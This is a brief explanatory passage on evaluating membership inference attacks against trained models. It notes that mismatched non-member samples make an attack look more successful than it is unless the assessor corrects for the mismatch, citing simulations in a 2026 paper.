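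A developer that did not randomly choose which examples to train on, and has only mismatched non-members, can still try to correct for the mismatch. In simulations in *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026), mismatched non-members made an attack look more successful than it was until the assessor adjusted for the mismatch.
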